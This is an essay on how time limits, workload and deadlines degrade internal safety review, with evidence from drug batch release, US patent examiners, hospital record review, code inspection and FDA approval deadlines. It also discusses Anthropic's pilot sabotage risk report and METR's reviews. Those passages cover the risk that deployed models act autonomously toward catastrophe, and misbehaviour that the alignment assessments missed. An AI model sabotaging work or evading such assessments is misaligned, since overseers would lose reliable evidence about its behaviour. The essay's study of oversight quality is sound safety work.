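# How time limits and workload affect the quality of internal safety review, and what this implies for AI release decisions

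## What internal safety review is and how its quality is measured

In an internal safety review, people in an organisation who did not work on a product or activity check whether it is safe enough to proceed. Drug manufacturers, aircraft makers and armed forces have long relied on such reviews. Companies that build frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable at the time, now use them too. Reviewers usually have limited time and more than one case, so the value of their approval depends partly on how well people check things under those conditions.

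### From the file to the signature

For example, when a factory makes a batch of tablets for sale in both the United States and the European Union, production staff first assemble the batch record. For the American market, its contents are listed in *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* in the eCFR, the US government's online text of its federal regulations. The record includes the dates of each significant step, the equipment used, the weights of the ingredients, the laboratory results, specimens of the labels, the yield, and the names of those who did each step and those who supervised or checked it.

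The record then goes to the factory's quality control unit, which eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* authorizes to approve or reject the batch. A reviewer there compares the entries with the master record, the approved recipe for the product. Suppose the yield is 104% of the theoretical figure, meaning more tablets came out than the ingredients should have produced, and the recipe allows at most 102%. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the unit to investigate any such unexplained discrepancy, look at other batches that may share the fault, and record its conclusions. Say the unit finds that a counting machine was badly set and the tablets are fine.

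A named individual, the Qualified Person, must now certify the batch for the European market. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) lists 21 things this person must ensure, including that the records are complete and that investigations have gone far enough to support certification. The Qualified Person may delegate these tasks, and so signs for much that other people checked. The certificate carries a name, a signature and a date, and the Qualified Person records the certification in a register. The batch stays in quarantine until then.

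The reviewer in this story did a file review, judging the case from its documents, records, logs or test results without handling a tablet or repeating the underlying work. The signature is the sign-off, the recorded act by which a named person or body approves the next step. Quarantine is the default outcome, which is what happens to a case if the reviewer runs out of time without finding a reason to refuse. Here nothing ships if the review is unfinished, but elsewhere a case can proceed by default.

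File review checks only the record, so it can miss a wrong weight written down by a technician if the number looks plausible. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* describes the same problem in scientific journals, where peer reviewers (outside experts who vet papers before publication) seldom get the data or code behind an analysis and would not realistically have time to check them if they did.

### Testing, inspection, audit and some awkward cases

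Testing produces the evidence that a reviewer later reads. In the tablet factory, laboratory tests establish the identity and strength of the active ingredient. Inspection is direct examination of the product. Staff take a representative sample of finished packs and examine the labels by eye, as eCFR requires elsewhere in the same part. In an outside audit, another organisation does the checking. One kind of check can supply evidence for another. For example, a Qualified Person may rely on an outside auditor's report about a supplier as part of the file they review.

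An example from an AI company is less clear-cut. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that its deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Two reviews were released with it, one by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the internal team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. This internal safety review went well beyond file review. METR (2025) worked from an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees, which is close to file review done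 by outsiders. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also had answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the company's report. The 2025 reviews were not sign-offs, because the models they covered were already in use.

Conversely, patent examination is file review, because the examiner judges a file and approves or refuses it. But it is not internal, since the applicant is an outsider, and it does not assess safety.

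A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bowman and colleagues chose to call their document a risk report instead, because it described the existing level of risk and did not claim to have reached a level fixed in advance. A reviewer of a safety case has to judge whether it shows that the system is safe enough, as well as whether its details are accurate, while a reviewer of a risk report can only judge whether the risk estimate is right.

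### Four constraints that are easy to confuse

People who say that a review was rushed may be referring to its time budget, deadline, workload or backlog. A time budget is the number of hours allotted to a check. A deadline is the date by which a decision is due, regardless of how many hours of work are left. Workload is the number and difficulty of cases a reviewer must handle in a given period. Backlog is the cases or findings that await review while new ones arrive.

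A time budget, a deadline and a heavy workload can each constrain a review without the others. A reviewer who has four hours for a batch record, no due date and no other work faces only a time budget. For some radioactive drugs, the only constraint is a deadline, because the drugs lose their activity quickly. eCFR's *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution* therefore lets a manufacturer release a batch of these drugs before the sterility tests end, provided it completes them as soon as possible. Hiring more reviewers would not shorten the tests, because their length depends on how fast microbes grow.

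The effect of workload is harder to isolate. A reviewer who clears forty short files a day, with unlimited time for each and no backlog or deadline, may still read the fortieth less well than the fourth. A backlog can delay reviews without making them worse, as when every file waits six weeks and then gets a careful, unhurried reading. How much the delay matters depends on what happens by default while a file waits. Keeping tablets in quarantine costs money, while a delay in reading fault reports about an aircraft that is still flying can endanger people.

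Evidence about one constraint does not necessarily apply to the other three. Extending a deadline, for example, does not help a reviewer whose hours stay the same. The four are easy to confuse partly because one often leads to another, as when a manager with a backlog cuts the hours per file.

### Why a weak review looks good from outside

The miss rate is the share of real defects that a review fails to find. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the reviewer refuses a sound file or flags it as defective. Thoroughness is a separate measure of what share of the required checks a reviewer performs, and how carefully. A careless reviewer can happen to find a defect that a thorough one misses because no item on the checklist covers it.

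In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, 20 are defective. The reviewer catches 14 of the 20 and raises no false alarms. Six defective files get through, so the miss rate is 6/20, or 30%. Of the 986 files the reviewer approves, 980 (99.4%) are sound.

Customers and executives see little besides the approved files, so 99.4% looks excellent to them, even though a reviewer who approved all 1,000 files unread would score 98%. The review raised the figure by only 1.4 percentage points. If the reviewer caught only 10 of the 20 defective files, the figure would fall from 99.4% to 99.0%, and hardly anyone would notice. The rarer the defects, the less people can learn about the quality of the review from the quality of the approved files.

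### Seeing less, or being readier to approve

The miss rate also does not show why reviewers miss defects. Two reviewers can miss the same number for different reasons, and signal detection theory, a standard model of how observers tell a signal from background noise, separates those reasons. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring AI systems as a search for cues that point to risk or problematic behaviour.

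In this model, each file raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Defective files raise more on average than sound ones, but suspicion varies within each group, so the bell curves for the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the usual version, in which the curves have equal spread and *d′* is measured in standard deviations. When *d′* is 0, the reviewer cannot tell sound files from defective ones. The criterion is the degree of suspicion at which the reviewer refuses a file, and it can change while *d′* stays the same.

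Some arithmetic for the same 1,000 files, now with false alarms allowed, gives three reviewers:

| Reviewer | *d′* | Refuses above (standard deviations over the average sound file) | Defects missed, of 20 | Sound files refused, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 155 |
| Readier to approve | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 65 |
| Sees less | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 302 |

The second and third reviewers each miss six defects, so only their false alarms, the good files they refuse, distinguish them. The second can still tell good files from bad as well as before but demands more evidence before refusing one, while the third has lost half the ability to tell them apart.

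The remedy depends on whether reviewers are seeing less or have changed their criterion for refusing a file. More hours should help a reviewer who no longer has time to open the test appendix. But a reviewer who has moved the criterion after learning that refusals annoy the boss might not refuse any more files even with extra time. Shortage of time may well have both effects at once. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of people who decide with AI help can miss a similar change, because accuracy and agreement with the AI can look the same while the threshold for accepting evidence has shifted.

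A reviewer who approves readily may be following the best policy. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold for a decision depends on how common the signal is and how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the signal is a defect, and there are 980 sound files for every 20 defective ones. If both errors are equally harmful, the reviewer should refuse only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to appear in a defective file as in a sound one. If a missed defect is 49 times as harmful as a needless refusal, the reviewer should refuse as soon as the evidence is more likely to appear in a defective file than in a sound one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a related result for people who take advice from an AI. Leaning towards acceptance improves their performance when the adviser is more accurate than they are,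 but can hurt it when the adviser is less accurate. A high approval rate therefore shows little about the quality of review until someone has estimated how harmful a missed defect would be.

### Four ways to measure, and what each leaves out

In the worked example, the number of defective files is known to be 20, but real organisations have to estimate it indirectly.

The most obvious way to measure the quality of review is to wait for harm. BioProcess International's *Avoiding errors with the batch release process* describes how unsuitable batches that pass review are discovered when the company, a consumer or medical staff notice a problem. US rules also require manufacturers to review complaints and recalls at least once a year. The great merit of this measure is that harm is what everyone ultimately cares about, but the evidence comes late. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial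 quality* (Margalida and Colomer, 2016) puts the time to correction for published errors at 136 days in *Science* and 233 in *Nature*. The measure also misses most of the defects that reviewers let through. If one defective file in ten leads to harm that anyone notices, the reviewer who let six through has a 53% chance of having no harm traced to them, and even one who approves everything has a 12% chance.

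In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but added that it would have been less confident had the model not already spent weeks in public use without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence about common, visible failures but weak evidence about rare ones. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some low-severity misbehaviour, from which METR drew the more worrying inference that similar problems might remain undetected.

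Instead of waiting, an organisation can have experts review the same files again. American drug rules require a yearly review of a representative number of batches, both approved and rejected. Including rejected batches is a good idea, since otherwise nobody finds the false alarms. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* cites a project that checked 67 recent peer-reviewed clinical trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 reported outcomes different from those in the trial's own protocol. Those checkers had a written plan to compare against. When the question calls for judgement, experts disagree, and *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* points to many studies in which reviewers' decisions on the same work correlated poorly. A second expert also reads the same file, with the same gaps in it.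 Re-review therefore gives a lower bound on the misses, plus an unknown amount of disagreement between experts.

A planted-error test avoids the problem of the unknown total. Somebody inserts known defects into the normal flow of cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. In the best-known example, researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 *British Medical Journal* reviewers, of whom between 418 and 522 reviewed each paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the reviewers caught an average of between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, missing roughly 70%. *The Peer Review Process* describes an earlier test, from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

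Planting errors is the only one of the four methods that yields a true miss rate, and some organisations do it routinely. But the rate covers only errors that somebody thought to plant, and real defects may be subtler or of a type nobody has imagined. Reviewers who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual. Journal reviewers advise an editor who decides, so their 70% should not be applied to a quality unit that can stop a shipment.

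The last option is to look at records of the reviewer's activity, such as which documents she opened, how long she kept them open, and which boxes she ticked. These records are quick and easy to collect, and they are the most direct evidence of thoroughness. They can also expose premature sign-off, where someone records a check as done when nobody did it. But they don't show whether the reading helped the reviewer find problems. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* summarises a training trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers spent 117 minutes on a manuscript with training and 109 without, a difference too small to count as an effect. Those times alone don't show whether either group caught any errors. They may not even measure reading time accurately, because a page can stay open while the reviewer is away, and people who know they are being timed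 will leave pages open.

### Hollnagel's trade-off

Writers on safety often explain hurried checks by the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) principle of the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Hollnagel (2013) argues in *The ETTO Principle* that people and organisations always trade the resources they spend preparing an activity against those they spend doing it. His point is partly moral, since he objects to studying failures apart from successes, as if the two had different origins. A reviewer who misses a problem while skimming a familiar section is working the same way she did on the many days when nothing went wrong.

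In Anthropic's pilot report, Bowman and colleagues chose completeness over speed. As a result, the report came out in late October but described risks as they stood in the summer, with only limited discussion of newer models. They also left some disagreements with their reviewers unresolved because they judged it better to publish than to wait for consensus.

The principle is a useful description, and it helps avoid blaming individuals for doing what their job demands. But it doesn't measure anything, and it would apply equally well to a company that spent twice as long on the same report. It can't be used to work out how many more defects a reviewer misses with three hours instead of four, or whether the fourth hour was catching any. Finding that out requires giving reviewers different amounts of time, or finding a place where their time already varies, and comparing what they miss.

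## Less time per file

A simple model gives a first idea of what a reviewer loses when the hours per file fall. It comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues developed for the US Navy during the Second World War to plan the hunt for submarines. Suppose a file contains one defect and the reviewer looks through the file at random. In each short interval, the chance of coming across the defect is the same, however long the search has already gone on. The chance of having found it by time *t* is then

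P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ (tau) is the average time the search would take with no limit on it. A reviewer who searches for one τ has a 63% chance of finding the defect, and one who searches for two has an 86% chance.

In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer has 40 hours, a τ of 20 minutes and a pile in which 5% of files are defective. With 100 files, each gets 24 minutes. The reviewer misses any given defect with probability exp(−1.2), or 30%, and lets through about 1.5 of the five defective files. With 200 files, each gets 12 minutes, the miss rate rises to 55%, and about 5.5 of the ten defective files get through, 3.6 times as many as with 100 files.

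The reviewer also catches more defects in the larger batch of files, about 4.5 instead of 3.5, so a manager who judged the review by the number of defects caught would conclude that it had improved.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that the reviewer recognises the defect on reaching it, never raises a false alarm, never tires, and starts searching usefully in the first minute. The last is optimistic. If it takes eight minutes to work out what a file is about, the reviewer has only 16 of the 24 minutes left for searching, or four of the 12, and the misses rise to about 2.2 and 8.2. The formula also assumes random search, which is pessimistic because people who read in order don't keep returning to the same page. A reviewer who could check everything in 12 minutes would miss no more defects when the allowance fell from 24 minutes to 12.

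Defects also differ in τ. Halving the time from 24 minutes to 12 hardly matters for a defect that takes two minutes to find, because the reviewer catches it either way. It also hardly matters for one that takes ten hours, which the reviewer misses 96% of the time with 24 minutes and 98% with 12. It matters most for defects in between, which a reviewer would probably find in 24 minutes but probably not in 12.

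### Patent examiners and their shrinking hours

The best evidence about real reviewers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Patent examiners do not assess safety, but the office cuts their hours per file by known amounts at known points in their careers. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and closed by July 2012. The study later appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* (Frakes and Wasserman 2017).

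An examiner reads the application, searches the prior art (earlier patents and other publications), compares the two, and writes to the applicant to accept or reject the claims. The applicant can then argue or amend. All of this takes the examiner 19 hours on average, though the case may stay open for years. Two grounds for rejection depend on the search. An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier document already covers it. An invention is obvious if a skilled person could have reached it from what was already known. Obviousness is the slowest ground to establish, and the examiner often has to piece several documents together to show it.

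The hours an examiner gets for each application depend on the technology and on the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS). Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%. A GS-14 examiner gets about half as much time as a GS-7 examiner for the same application. The table gives the hours allowed for a simple technology and a complex one, and the rise in the grant rate that Frakes and Wasserman estimated at each grade.

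| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
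| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Frakes and Wasserman estimate the total rise at 9 to 19 percentage points across all their methods. The office granted 68% of all applications in the period, and they calculate that giving every examiner GS-7 hours would have lowered that by about 14 points. They put this at 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year in the working paper, and at 40,000 in *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), their submission to the Patent Office.

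### Separating time from experience

Senior examiners differ from junior ones in more than the time they get per file. An earlier study by Lemley and Sampat found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. The law blog Written Description (2014) listed three possible reasons: senior examiners might be out of touch with recent science, captured by pro-patent interests, or short of time. The blog took the promotion data as evidence for the third.

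Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so the estimated rise can't be explained by lenient examiners staying longer or rising higher. They could also separate the effect of grade from that of experience, because examiners with the same number of years in the office often hold different grades, particularly from GS-12 upwards. Allowing for experience cut the estimated rise from 19.0 points to 10.8.

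The study's most persuasive evidence is that examiners' grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell back. The rates should have climbed steadily if examiners became more lenient with age. New GS-14 examiners granted about 11 points more than they had as new GS-12s, but the rate had fallen by about seven points for those who stayed at GS-14 into a ninth year. Pay rises within a grade, which don't cut examiners' hours, brought no comparable jump.

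Another worry is that senior examiners might get better applications. Supervisors assign cases within a technical group more or less at random. As a check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at the share of applications from large organisations, which an examiner can't influence. That share rose somewhat over the lowest grades but was flat from GS-12 on. In later work they acknowledged evidence that examiners specialise within groups, but argued that this specialisation is unrelated to whether an application deserves a patent.

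Looser supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. The last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign some or all of their decisions alone. Grant rates rose at the earlier promotions too, where the formal rules on supervision stayed the same, but a supervisor may informally trust a GS-12 more than a GS-9. Frakes and Wasserman concede this, but answer that supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then gradually tighten again to produce the pattern in the data, which seems unlikely.

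### Which checks suffered

The types of rejection also suggest that time is the cause. The share of rejections based on obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, from an average of about 45%. Rejections because the subject matter can't be patented or the invention has no use, which require no search, did not fall. This is roughly what the search model predicts when easy and difficult checks compete for the same hours.

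Examiners also seem to have searched less. The share of prior art in granted patents that the examiner, rather than the applicant, had found fell by 4.0 points, from an average of about 55%. Frakes and Wasserman call this a crude measure, and it excludes applications that were not granted.

These changes are small compared with the rise of 9 to 19 points in grants. One reason may be that the measures are too coarse, since an obviousness rejection counts the same whether it is decisive or easily answered. Another may be that examiners became more willing to approve applications as well as less able to see defects. Frakes and Wasserman explain in their *Online Appendix to Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing* that examiners historically earned work credits at the first decision and again when the case closed, whether the patent was granted or the applicant abandoned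 it. A grant closes the case immediately, while a rejection invites a reply. The credit rules stay the same on promotion, but an examiner with fewer hours per credit has more reason to want the case closed. The study can't separate how much of the rise in grants came from greater willingness to approve and how much from missed defects.

### Were the extra patents bad ones?

A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean that examiners missed more flawed applications, because some of the rejections they no longer made may have been mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and look for signs that the additional patents were weak.

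They judge patents mainly by whether owners renew them. Owners have to pay to keep a patent in force and tend to drop worthless ones. Patents granted at GS-14 were 24% less likely to be renewed after four years than patents granted at GS-7, and 47% less likely after eight. Later patents also cited the GS-14 patents somewhat less than those granted at GS-11 or GS-12, though hardly less than those granted at GS-7.

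The drop in renewals is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. If the grant rate would be about 54% with GS-7 hours and is 19 points higher at GS-14, the extra patents make up 19/73, or 26%, of what a GS-14 examiner grants. Even if owners abandoned all of them, the average renewal rate would fall by at most 26%. The four-year figure would require nearly all the extra patents to be worthless to their owners, and the eight-year figure would be impossible. Either hurried examination also reduces the value of patents that would have been granted anyway, or something besides time is affecting renewals. The evidence still suggests that less time leads to weaker patents, but the size of the effect shouldn't be taken literally.

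### The drug patents

The later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), has a better measure of quality. Frakes and Wasserman took US patents on approved drugs and checked whether the European Patent Office had allowed the matching applications. The European office applies similar legal standards but spends more on each case and has examiners work in teams, so its decision amounts to a fallible but expert second review.

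Drug companies patent a drug's active ingredient first and later seek secondary patents on features such as its dosage or how patients take it. An examiner can search for a chemical structure fairly quickly, but deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug was obvious takes broader searching and more judgement. Having less time should therefore harm the review of secondary patents more than the review of active-ingredient patents.

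The share of an examiner's secondary patents that were also allowed in Europe fell by 9.7 percentage points between the year before a promotion and the year after, from an average of 86%. The share for active-ingredient patents fell by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, although that comparison had only 162 observations. The office's records gave the exact day of each promotion, so the researchers could also track the change by quarter. The European allowance rate was flat before the promotion, dropped immediately after it, stayed low for several quarters and then slowly rose towards its old level.

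Examiners apparently learn to work within the new allowance and recover much of what they lost. Three promotions separate GS-11 from GS-14. If each one permanently lowered results by 9.7 points, patents from GS-14 examiners would do about 29 points worse than those from GS-11 examiners, but in a separate comparison of grades Frakes and Wasserman found a gap of only about ten. Examiners may also relax after a promotion and later resume their earlier effort, a possibility the researchers take seriously. In a short commentary on the original study, Frakes and Wasserman had already suggested phasing in each cut over a year to give examiners time to adjust.

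In 2010, the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, a change unrelated to promotion. Afterwards, the European office's allowance of secondary drug patents rose, but its allowance of active-ingredient patents did not. Promotion also had a weaker effect where the European office had acted first and its search report might have been available to the American examiner. Both results fit the explanation that examiners lacked time much better than the explanation that they became lazy after promotion.

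Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more hours on secondary drug patents would cost about $20 million a year and save about $32 million in later litigation. The estimated saving ranges from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so lower legal costs alone would probably, but not certainly, cover the expense. Earlier generic competition would add far larger savings by making drugs cheaper, though weaker patent protection might also discourage companies from developing new ones.

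### Newer tests, and the office today

Kim and Oh (2017), in *Examination workloads, grant decision bias and examination quality of patent office*, found that examiners become more likely to grant patents as their workload rises, and that appeal bodies then reverse more of those grants. A reversal is stronger evidence of an error than a lapsed renewal is, but only challenged decisions can be reversed.

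Shu, Tian and Zhan (2022), in *Patent quality, firm value, and investor underreaction*, measured how busy patent examiners were by the number of patents each granted in a year. Patents from busy examiners received fewer later citations. The same examiner's patents also got worse after a large increase in workload. Lenient examiners grant more patents whether or not they are busy, but the results held after controlling for leniency.

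Shu and colleagues treat a lawsuit by a patent's owner as evidence that the patent is good, because nobody pays to enforce a bad one. Frakes and Wasserman, however, treat frequent lawsuits over drug patents as evidence that the patents are bad, because generic manufacturers effectively start those disputes by attacking patents that look weak. Each interpretation is defensible in its own setting, but litigation should carry little weight as a measure of patent quality because its meaning changes so easily between settings.

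None of these studies is a controlled experiment. In 2017, Frakes and Wasserman asked the Patent Office to run one by deliberately varying examination time. They also warned that the effects of promotion are very hard to separate from those of experience in the lower grades, where examiners move up quickly.

Patent examiners still have limited time per application. A junior examiner gets 30.2 hours for an application about fishing lures, and the most senior examiners get less than half that, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In focus groups, nearly 50 examiners told GAO that they put output ahead of quality. By the patent office's own figures for fiscal 2023, 16% of patents failed at least one of the four legal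 requirements.

### When the reviewer finds nothing

Examiners with less time grant more patents because approval is the default. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner must grant it unless she can state a ground for refusal. Cutting her search time therefore makes approval more likely, even if she judges the evidence she finds as strictly as before.

Where files stay blocked until someone approves them, the same shortage of time holds up sound files. Suppose the reviewer with 200 files and 40 hours spends 24 minutes on each of the first 100 and never opens the rest. If unopened files go through, 1.5 defective files escape from the first half and all five from the second, for a total of 6.5, compared with 5.5 if she had spread her time over all 200. If unopened files stay blocked, only 1.5 defective files escape, but 95 sound files sit in the queue with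 the five defective ones. The tablets in quarantine are blocked by default in this way, and so is a new drug in the United States, which its maker can't sell without the regulator's approval, although the regulator has deadlines of its own.

A rule that blocks unopened files gives only limited protection, however, because the quality reviewer may open a batch record, read it for problems and sign if she sees none. She is then in the examiner's position, and a quick reading leads to approval. An unfinished review ends in refusal only if she has to confirm specific facts before signing, for example that each required test took place and gave an acceptable result. If she runs out of time before confirming them all, the file fails. She will refuse more sound files this way, and people waiting for them will complain, which is presumably why organisations find it hard to keep such a rule strict.

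### Twenty minutes with a medical record

More time has looked better so far, at least until the reviewer has found everything she can. But a well-known method in medicine, the Global Trigger Tool, deliberately limits review time. The nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed it to estimate how often hospital care harms patients. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) allows a reviewer at most 20 minutes per patient record, however long the record is. Two reviewers, usually nurses, work separately and do not read the record from beginning to end. They look for triggers, such as a dose of a drug that reverses an opioid overdose, and when they find one, they read the surrounding entries to see whether the patient was harmed. A doctor then rules on their findings.

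Classen, Resar, Griffin and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, tried three methods of detecting harm on 795 records from three American hospitals. Together they found 393 harms. Trigger reviewers found 354 of them with twenty minutes of directed reading per record, automated screening of billing codes found 35, and voluntary reports by staff accounted for four. But nobody read the records at length, and the 393 excludes any harms that all three methods missed.

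In a harder test, *Performance Characteristics of a Methodology to Quantify Adverse Events over Time in Hospitalized Patients* (Sharek, Parry, Goldmann and colleagues, 2011) compared ordinary reviewers at ten North Carolina hospitals with a team of experienced users of the same tool. Hospital staff detected 49% of the adverse events that the experienced team detected, and outside contractors detected 34%. Agreement between reviewers was between 0.40 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

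A miss rate of half or more is tolerable here because the tool estimates how often harm occurs. If reviewers miss roughly the same share of harms every month, the hospital can still see whether care is getting better, and 20-minute readings let it sample more patients. Averaging doesn't help someone deciding whether a single file is safe to release, and the same miss rate would be alarming there. The time cap's success is therefore weak support for capping the time of people who approve or refuse.

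### Reading speed in software inspection

Programmers have studied reading speed more directly, since lines of code are easy to count. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, by developers who recorded their own reviews during a training course. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after allowing for the developer's ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or slower, developers found more than half the defects in their code. A reviewer keeping to that pace can read at most 8,000 lines in a 40-hour week, and AI coding systems can produce that much far more quickly.

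The developers were checking their own work, so this was not independent review. They also chose their own pace. Each defect takes time to deal with, so finding more defects may have slowed them down, which would explain part of the relationship. Treating 200 lines as a threshold would be rash, but the general result agrees with the patent studies.

How reviewers use their time also matters. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had graduate students look for faults in written software requirements. Some read however they liked, some used a general checklist, and some followed a scenario, which is a procedure for finding one particular class of fault. Students with scenarios found faults at a rate about 35% higher than the others, while those with the checklist did no better than those who read freely. Apparently reviewers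 need to know where to look and what to do there, and a list of things to bear in mind doesn't give them that.

In the search model, a short structured search finds more defects than a longer random one if its procedure covers enough of them. Suppose a procedure cuts τ from 20 minutes to five for the defects it covers and finds none of the others. A reviewer who follows it for 12 minutes finds 91% of the covered defects, while one who reads at random for 24 minutes finds 70% of all defects. The short search therefore finds more if the procedure covers more than about 77% of the defects that occur.

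Decades of recorded failures give some idea of that percentage for tablets or hospital care. Nobody knows it for a new kind of product, and a reviewer who spends every minute on the procedure has no time to look for defects the procedure doesn't cover.

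## Deadlines and the decisions made just before them

A deadline can change a decision even when the reviewer's hours stay the same. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for a drug application and finds an odd liver result in the thirtieth hour. She asks the manufacturer for the patients' records, which take ten minutes to request and five weeks to arrive. With no deadline, she works on other files until the records arrive. If the decision is due in three weeks, she makes it without them and still works her full 40 hours. Consulting outside experts also takes weeks but little of the reviewer's own time.

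When files share a deadline, extra time spent on one also leaves less for the others. A reviewer with 40 hours and ten files due on the same Friday has an average of four hours per file. If the first seven take five hours each, the last three have to share five. Those three are likely to be harder cases, because people tend to settle clear cases as they come and leave the doubtful ones open.

### The 1992 user-fee law

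US drug approval is a good place to look for these effects because Congress imposed deadlines on reviewers who had worked without them for two decades. Critics had complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, was slow to review new drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, manufacturers pay fees that help fund the reviews, and the FDA has to finish nine in ten on time. Priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, got a limit of six months. Other drugs got 12 months, cut to 10 in 1997. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that missing these targets put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, while the damage from a poor decision would emerge slowly, if at all.

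A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a missed deadline does not result in approval. The FDA can also meet a deadline by turning a drug down and sending the work back to the manufacturer. The law also paid for more reviewers, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The change therefore tested the effect of deadlines more than the effect of how many hours reviewers had.

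Carpenter and colleagues used a survival model, which analyzes how long something takes to happen, to study 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. The model is based on the hazard, which here is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in a given month if it hasn't already done so. They used the Cox version, which lets the hazard vary freely from month to month and estimates how much a given factor multiplies it. They estimated the effect of the deadline this way, adjusting for staff numbers, the year of submission and the manufacturer.

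For priority drugs, the hazard in the sixth month was 17.5 times as high under the deadline as before the law, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 39. The same comparison gave ratios of 2.1 for month four, 1.2 for month five, 11.1 for month seven and 1.5 for month eight. Most of the surge came in the deadline month, and some came in the month after.

For standard drugs, the peak moved with the deadline. When the limit was 12 months, the ratio was 11.7 in month 12 and 0.4 in month 10. After Congress cut the limit to 10 months, the ratio was 7.8 in month 10 and 3.8 in month 12. The drop after month 10 could be due to chance, but the natural length of a review can't explain why the peak moved.

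### The dispute over safety

In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the most serious warning a US drug label can carry. They originally reported severe problems in 14% of the deadline drugs and 3% of the rest.

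The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, so that timing does little to distinguish one drug from another. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quotes Carpenter as saying that nobody could point to a single case and claim two more months would have made the difference. He thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and pay for many more staff.

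In July, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes the FDA had found but maintained his conclusion and said the agency's records also contained errors, KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. His corrected rates were 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5% of the 226 others, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

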